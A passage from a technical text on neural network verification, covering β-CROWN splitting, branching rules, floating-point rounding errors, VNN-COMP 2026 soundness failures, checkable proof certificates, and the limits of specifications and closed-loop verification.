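With β = 1/2, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.25 at every point of the original domain. In the active case, the checker subtracts the β term instead. It uses gradient ascent to find good values for β and the slopes together.

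The same device improves the limits on hidden neurons. In the inactive case, 2x is at most 2x − (2x + 1) = −1, so the second neuron is inactive too and f is exactly 0.75. The effect on each case is:

| Case | Condition ignored | Condition in the final bound | Condition in the hidden limits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 1 ≤ 0 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2x + 1 ≥ 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

One split is now enough to prove that f is above 0.5.

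Branch and bound on neurons is complete if it can settle every case in which no unstable neuron remains. Plain CROWN with splitting is not complete, because it cannot recognise impossible cases. If the first neuron of f is inactive and the second active, the formula for f becomes −2x + 0.75, which falls to −1.25 at x = 1. No neuron is left to split, so the checker is stuck with a negative bound for a case that contains no inputs. β-CROWN has one multiplier for each condition:

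f(x) ≥ −2x + 0.75 + β₁(2x + 1) − β₂(2x)

If β₁ = β₂ + 1, the right-hand side equals 1.75 + β₂, which grows without limit as β₂ increases. Because the right-hand side is a lower bound, the case is impossible, and the checker discards it.

The main benefit was speed. The two verifiers were compared on 100 robustness queries about a small photograph classifier, with a limit of one hour each. An earlier verifier that solved linear programs took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,000 subproblems and timed out on 36 per cent of queries. β-CROWN took 118 seconds on average, examined about 208,000 subproblems and timed out on 3 per cent. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since the earlier verifier's figures came from its own developers. But β-CROWN could also examine far more subproblems in less time because a graphics processor can bound thousands of them in one batch.

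Results from the 2026 competition give some idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, which stops after α-CROWN and does not split, proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Some of the gap comes from benchmarks that only α,β-CROWN attempted.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

The checker can split either the input domain, as in the interval proof, or the states of a neuron. Cutting each input's range in half produces 2^d boxes for d inputs. The aircraft networks have five inputs, so this gives only 32 boxes, and each cut can tighten the limits on all 300 neurons. Fixing the state of one neuron removes the approximation at that neuron but may do little to tighten the limits on the others.

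With many inputs, splitting on neurons becomes more effective than splitting input ranges. Take the previous section's network, which applies f to the average of 784 inputs between −1 and 1. Halving the range of one input moves one end of the average's range from 1 to about 0.9987. A checker would need at least 2^784 boxes, wherever it made the cuts, to keep the average from varying by more than 1 within each box. A single split on the first neuron, according to whether the average is below or above −0.5, proves the stricter property, just as it does with one input.

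PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of large ReLU networks, while CORA splits inputs and neurons together. Curved activation functions don't have two linear states as ReLU does, so α,β-CROWN uses a more general form of neuron splitting for them.

Input splitting has a slightly weaker guarantee than neuron splitting, which always ends because the number of cases is finite. As boxes shrink, the bounds on them approach the true values, so the search on a box-shaped domain eventually ends if the smallest margin is positive. If it is negative, there is a small region of counterexamples, and testing the centre of every box will eventually find one. If it is exactly zero, the search may never end.

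### Choosing the next split

The order of splits can greatly affect the size of the search. A widely used rule for choosing the next split, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each candidate would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from that estimate, computes actual bounds for both cases of each, and chooses the split with the best result. In the β-CROWN experiments, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the average time on the photograph classifier from 226 to 118 seconds.

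Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead instead of one. This takes a lot of computation, so they do it only near the start of the search, where a bad choice affects everything that follows. In Marabou, they score a split by how many other neurons it settles, favouring splits that settle similar numbers in both cases. If a split settles a neurons in one case and b in the other, its score is ab/(a + b + 1), so five and five scores 2.3, while nine and one scores 0.8. The trial splits can also produce facts that hold without any split. For example, a neuron that is active in both cases of a trial is also active in the original problem. Davis and colleagues report solving up to 57 per cent more queries in tests on Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

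The false counterexamples from the linear bound can also guide the choice of which neuron to split. For f with slope 1, the false candidate was x = −1, where the bound is 1 below the true value. The first neuron's lower line is −1 there although its output is 0, and the second neuron's upper line is exact. All of the error comes from the first neuron, so the checker should split it. Li and colleagues choose splits this way. They point out that the width of a neuron's range can be a misleading guide to its error. A neuron with limits −2 and 18 has an error of only 1 when its sum is 8, while one with limits −4 and 4 has an error of 2 when its sum is 0. On image classifiers, their rule led to smaller searches and shorter times than established rules.

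A checker can also learn the rule from experience, which makes sense for many queries about the same network. Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train an agent, first to imitate Marabou's existing rules and then to improve on them through trial and error. On nearly 3,000 robustness queries about an aircraft network, the agent's average time was 56.2 per cent lower than with the weakest built-in rule but only 5.88 per cent lower than with the best one. Compared with the best rule, the agent saves about 20 seconds per query, so it takes roughly 350 queries to recover the two hours spent on training. The agent also reduced the number of timeouts from 144 to 122.

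A checker can save time by skipping steps as well as by choosing better ones. Bounds usually improve with every split along a path, so Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, split several neurons at once and then search backwards for the earliest point at which the bound becomes positive. They search backwards because a proof three splits earlier covers eight times as many activation patterns. The bound occasionally gets worse after a split, since α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes each time. This happened somewhere along 28 per cent of paths on one of the five networks examined, but along fewer than 3 per cent on the other four. Over 500 queries, the method reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

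## What a verdict does and does not guarantee

A checker's answer of "proved" does not by itself show that a network is safe to use. The computer running the network has to compute the function that the checker analysed, and no bug in the checker can have affected the answer. The query also has to capture what people want, and the rest of the system has to behave as they assumed.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

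The proofs about f so far used real numbers. Computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds the result of each operation. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012. Between 2 and 4, they are twice as far apart.

Rounding can reverse a verdict when the margin is tiny. Take the property that f(x) is above 1.7499999 for every x from 0 to 1. In real arithmetic f(x) is exactly 1.75 there, so the property holds with a margin of 0.0000001. Now let x be the first 32-bit number after 0.5, which is 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴. The computer evaluates f as follows:

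1. 2x is 1 + 2⁻²³, with no rounding.
2. 2x + 1 should be 2 + 2⁻²³, but this lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 2.
3. The difference between the two neurons is 2 − (1 + 2⁻²³) = 1 − 2⁻²³.
4. Adding 0.75 gives 1.75 − 2⁻²³, or about 1.74999988.

This is below 1.7499999, so the property fails for the network as it runs. Monotonicity fails too, because the output at x = 0.5 is exactly 1.75 and a slightly larger input gives a smaller output. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a similar example for SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). SoftSign never decreases in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 as x increases from 15 to 15.00000286.

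Rounding cannot make the original property, that f is positive on [−1, 1], false. Adding up the worst rounding error of each step shows that the computed output is always within about 0.00000024 of the exact one, and the smallest margin is 0.75. The same reasoning works for any network if we can bound its rounding error over the whole domain and the margin is larger than that bound. Bounding the error is harder for a large network because errors pass from layer to layer. Rounding errors also depend on the order of the additions, so two programs that run the same network can produce slightly different outputs.

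Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false proofs of robustness in three image classifiers. The certifier, whose code was formally verified, compares the margin at an image with the largest change that a slope limit allows, much like the grid argument for f. Slope limits are usually too high, so the method usually requires a larger margin than necessary. This extra margin did not always absorb rounding errors. Murray found false certificates for all three classifiers, but only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. A second search, using ordinary test images and the usual distances, found none.

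Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding problem much worse. Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then changed the output biases to cancel this. In real arithmetic the change has almost no effect. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the rounding errors in the output became about a million times larger. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual distance. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. With a photograph classifier altered in the same way, the number was 370, or 7.9 per cent of the certified images. Rounding therefore matters in practice to a buyer who does not trust a network's supplier.

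Murray keeps the slope limit for the real-number function and adds a separate bound on rounding error, which must hold at every input within the stated distance. On most of the networks tested, adding this bound eliminated few certificates. It eliminated the most on the photograph classifier, but measuring the network in higher precision recovered most of them. ERAN, an older tool that also accounts for rounding, could certify almost nothing in 32-bit arithmetic on four of the five image classifiers in the comparison, because its allowance for its own rounding errors was so large. PyRAT's developers also say that their tool is sound for floating point, but only when it runs on a CPU.

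A more literal approach is to translate the network into C and check it with tools made for ordinary software, which can model every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight such tools on 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered correctly for 11 per cent of the programs, answered wrongly for 3 per cent, and did not settle the rest, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent hardly helped.

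### Who accepts the gap

The user accepts this gap by writing `real` in the VNN-LIB queries for f. Roy and colleagues explain that the user thereby lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers, and acknowledges that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. A user who wants an answer about 32-bit arithmetic writes `float32` instead. For the property "f(x) is above 1.7499999 on [0, 1]", the right answer is UNSAT with `real` and SAT with `float32`. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude the many existing solvers that reason about real numbers, so they made the assumption explicit.

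The gap is easier to overlook when the checker's calculation is hidden. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a company show that its network passed a check without revealing the weights. Systems that produce these proofs usually represent decimals with whole numbers, which loses more precision than floating point. In *Azkaban*, Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier systems of this kind were unsound because they did not account for this loss.

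Rounding can produce an unjustified certificate. Suppose the true lower bound on a margin is −0.004 and the system keeps two decimal places. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.00, which passes a test that the margin is at least zero. A sound system must round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which here gives −0.01 and no certificate. Azkaban keeps its interval calculations sound in this way, and it certifies fairness up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier system.

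### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Checkers also make mistakes that have nothing to do with rounding. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists the answers in its main track that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Number | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP |
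| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had none. Most of Agate's total probably came from one bug. Its developer reports that a last-minute error in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The results fit this explanation, because almost all of Agate's penalties were for properties that other tools had refuted, and the organisers accepted none of its counterexamples. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar earlier case, in which NeuralSAT and CORA lost points because of a small difference in output format.

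The table combines false proofs, which are hard to notice, with faulty or missing counterexamples, which are easy to detect. The competition report does not give a separate count for each.

A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2026, ACT proved all 200 queries about vision transformers, a type of image network, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so ACT received full points. ACT's proofs may well have been correct. But according to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou also proved every query in a vision transformer benchmark in 2023, and the organisers later found those results unsound.

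### When is a counterexample valid?

Because of rounding, a verifier and the organisers' software can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. This changes the problem being checked, because an accepted counterexample may not satisfy the original constraints.

The function g is negative between −0.75625 and −0.75375. On the domain from −0.7537 to 1, it is positive, with a minimum of 0.01 at the left end. If a tolerance of 0.0001 also applies to the input, a tool can submit x = −0.7538 as a counterexample, since g is −0.01 there. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would be counted as correct.

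The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the domain. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any proof reported by another tool. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the result does not count against other tools.

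Two contradictory answers can both score under this rule, and this seems to have happened on a cruise control benchmark with 50 queries. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them and Vibecheck refuted 17, and neither received a penalty. Those counts add up to 51, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least one query. The organisers acknowledge that their reference software also rounds, so for the closest cases the rule makes the result reproducible, but the result still depends on that software.

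### Testing the verifiers

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, so it does not depend on one tool catching another's mistake. Training a network to fail at chosen points tends to make it fail nearby as well, where a simple search would find the failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained each network both to give the wrong class at the planted points by only a small margin and to give the right class at points that attacks had found in recent rounds of training. They also included queries without planted counterexamples, so that a developer could not assume that every property was false.

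The benchmark exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported all nine false properties as proved when they split on neurons. The bug was in a software library that both tools used. The network contained an average pooling layer, which replaces each small patch of values with its average. The library assumed that the patch always moves by its own width from one position to the next, but in this network it did not. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

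Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence than it seems, especially since many tools now share code. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* used a version of SoundnessBench in which every property was false, so any claimed proof indicated a bug in the verifier. In 2026, Vibecheck, PyRAT and CORA each proved 14 of SoundnessBench's 60 queries without penalty, so the 2026 version probably includes true properties again. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on that version and α,β-CROWN received one. The organisers say they will consider using known answers to judge future results.

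Testing a verifier has the same limits as testing a network. A tool that passes every query in SoundnessBench may still contain a bug that only appears with a type of layer the benchmark doesn't include.

### Certificates that another program can check

As a stronger safeguard, the verifier can output its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. The counterexample already serves as the proof for a SAT answer, but an UNSAT answer needs a certificate that covers the whole domain.

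Here is a complete certificate for the property that f is positive. It has one row for each pattern of neuron states. In each row, we assume that the property fails, so f(x) ≤ 0, and add up inequalities that would then have to be true:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inequalities | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0.75 ≤ 0 | 0.75 ≤ 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 2x + 1.75 ≤ 0 and −2x − 1 ≤ 0 | 0.75 ≤ 0 |
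| Inactive | Active | 2x + 1 ≤ 0 and −2x ≤ 0 | 1 ≤ 0 |
| Active | Active | 1.75 ≤ 0 | 1.75 ≤ 0 |

Every sum is false, so no counterexample exists. The checking program only has to confirm that the rows cover all the cases, that the inequalities belong to the query, and that the additions are right. In larger problems, the certificate also gives a number to multiply each inequality by before adding. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

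Marabou was the first verifier to produce certificates of this kind (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). If a rounding error in Marabou produces a false proof, the check fails at the faulty row and the user gets a warning. The main drawback is that the number of rows in a certificate can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier recorded but did not need. The best method made certificates 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and checks 30 to 88 per cent faster.

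The proof format in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) leaves out more, recording only the patterns of neuron states (the first two columns of the table above). One row can stand for many patterns if the verifier ruled them all out together. Since most leading verifiers split on neurons, they can produce this format with little extra work. The checking program has to find each contradiction again with a linear programming solver. In their tests on 400 queries about 16 networks, it was much faster than earlier checkers.

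The checking program by Duong and colleagues has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier, so it is much easier to inspect. But it relies on Gurobi, a large commercial solver whose code outsiders cannot read. They suggest using several solvers to guard against errors in any one of them.

Marabou's certificates avoid this problem because they already contain the multipliers, but the program that checks the certificates can have faults. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a replacement in Imandra, a language in which they could also prove the checker correct.

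Certificates do not yet cover every method that verifiers use to save time. One such method replaces the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. On the domain [−1, 0.3], for example, the second neuron of f outputs between 0 and 0.6. We can delete it and replace the constant 0.75 with the interval from 0.15 to 0.75. The smaller network's lowest possible output is 0.15, so f is positive on this domain. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a two-part certificate for this method. One part proves the property for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's outputs include all those of the original. They expected this to make certificates shorter, but had not yet tested it.

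The 2026 competition did not require certificates for UNSAT answers, although the organisers name this as a long-term goal. Even a correct certificate would usually prove a statement about real numbers, so it would not account for rounding errors.

### What the query leaves out

A proof covers only the domain and property in the query. For example, a proof might show that a digit classifier gives the same answer when each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most 0.1. Rotating the image by a few degrees changes some pixels at the edge of a stroke from nearly black to nearly white, a change of almost 1. A person would hardly notice the rotation, but the rotated image is outside the proof's domain.

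Verifying robustness to rotations requires a different domain, in which the angle is the input and a first layer computes the pixels. Enlarging the ball of allowed pixel changes does not work. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a ball that allows a change of 1 in every pixel contains every possible image, including clear pictures of other digits, so no useful classifier could be robust on it.

The property can also be too weak. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust if robustness only means that the label never changes. For this reason Murray also reports verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified. If a tenth of the test images show cats, this classifier scores 100 per cent for robustness but 10 per cent for verified robust accuracy. Calculating this measure requires correct labels, which are available for test images but not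 for new images in use.

A property can also be too strict. For example, 35 networks violated the aircraft property φ₂, but in a way that turned out to be acceptable. No checker can detect that a property is too strict or too weak, because in both cases the query is valid and has a correct answer.

### Can people specify the harms they fear?

Researchers disagree about whether this approach could extend to much more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, argues that it could. The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be only that the probability of harm stays below some limit.

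Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, from the same year, argues that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. Dickson doubts that anyone can build accurate enough models of things like human bodies and societies, or collect enough data about their current state to use such models.

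We can check that a machine that makes DNA to order never makes a sequence on a given list, because this means comparing one string of letters with others. We can't check in the same way that it never makes anything that could start an epidemic, since that depends on how an unknown organism would behave in human bodies and on what people would do with it.

Supporters of the proposal can reply that the model does not need to be complete. Engineers already rely on cautious models of bridges and aircraft that overstate the dangers, and a safety rule can forbid more than necessary. For the DNA machine, the rule could allow only sequences that experts have already approved. The guarantee would then be real, but the machine would be less useful, and the approved list would still depend on human judgement.

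Writing proofs seems to have become less of an obstacle since 2024, given Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries. This helps the proposal but does not answer Dickson's main objection, because those proofs concern what a program does inside a computer, where the rules are known exactly. The simulators written by language models, described earlier, also give the objection some support, since a planner that relies on them can be drawn to their errors.

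The case for verification is therefore strongest when the harm can be defined by a system's inputs and outputs, such as issuing a forbidden command or exceeding a speed limit. When the harm consists of what other people or living things do later, the verdict depends mostly on a model of how they will behave, and nobody has yet shown how to validate such a model for harms on that scale.

### A verified network in an unsafe system

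The same problem exists on a small scale whenever a network controls something. Suppose a cart on a track from −1 to 1 moves left by 0.1 × f(x) at each step, where x is its position. A checker has proved that f is positive on the whole track, so the cart always moves left. If it starts at 0, it reaches −0.175 after one step and −0.315 after two. After 11 steps it is at about −1.04, beyond the end of the track, even though every output satisfied the verified property.

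To prove that the cart stays on the track, we need to analyse the network and the cart together, because each output changes the next input. This is called closed-loop verification. A common method starts with a set of possible positions, computes a set that is sure to contain every position after one step, and repeats this for each later step.

Small inaccuracies can build up quickly. If the cart starts at a position x between −0.5 and 0, its next position is 0.8x − 0.175, which lies between −0.575 and −0.175, so the range shrinks from a width of 0.5 to 0.4. But a checker that uses only the separate ranges of x and f(x) gets a range from −0.675 to −0.075, which is 0.6 wide, and the next step starts from this wider range. After enough steps, the computed range can be too wide to prove anything, even if the cart is safe.

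This kind of verification has its own annual competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools, including CORA and CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, were tested on 12 benchmarks in which neural networks act as controllers.

Another method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the system, rather like energy. If the number falls at every step throughout a suitable region, the system stays in the region and settles down. The checker has to consider only one step instead of following the system through many, so inaccuracies do not build up. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* contained 80 queries of this kind. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 and found violations in the other 12. NNV and PyRAT found some of the violations but proved none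 of the true properties.

Both methods depend on equations for the physical system. We assumed that the cart moves by exactly 0.1 × f(x). If the wheels slip or the position sensor is slightly wrong, the proof no longer applies unless the query allowed for such errors. The earlier proof about the car in a crosswind did so by assuming limits on the wind and the sensor error, but someone still has to confirm those limits by measurement.
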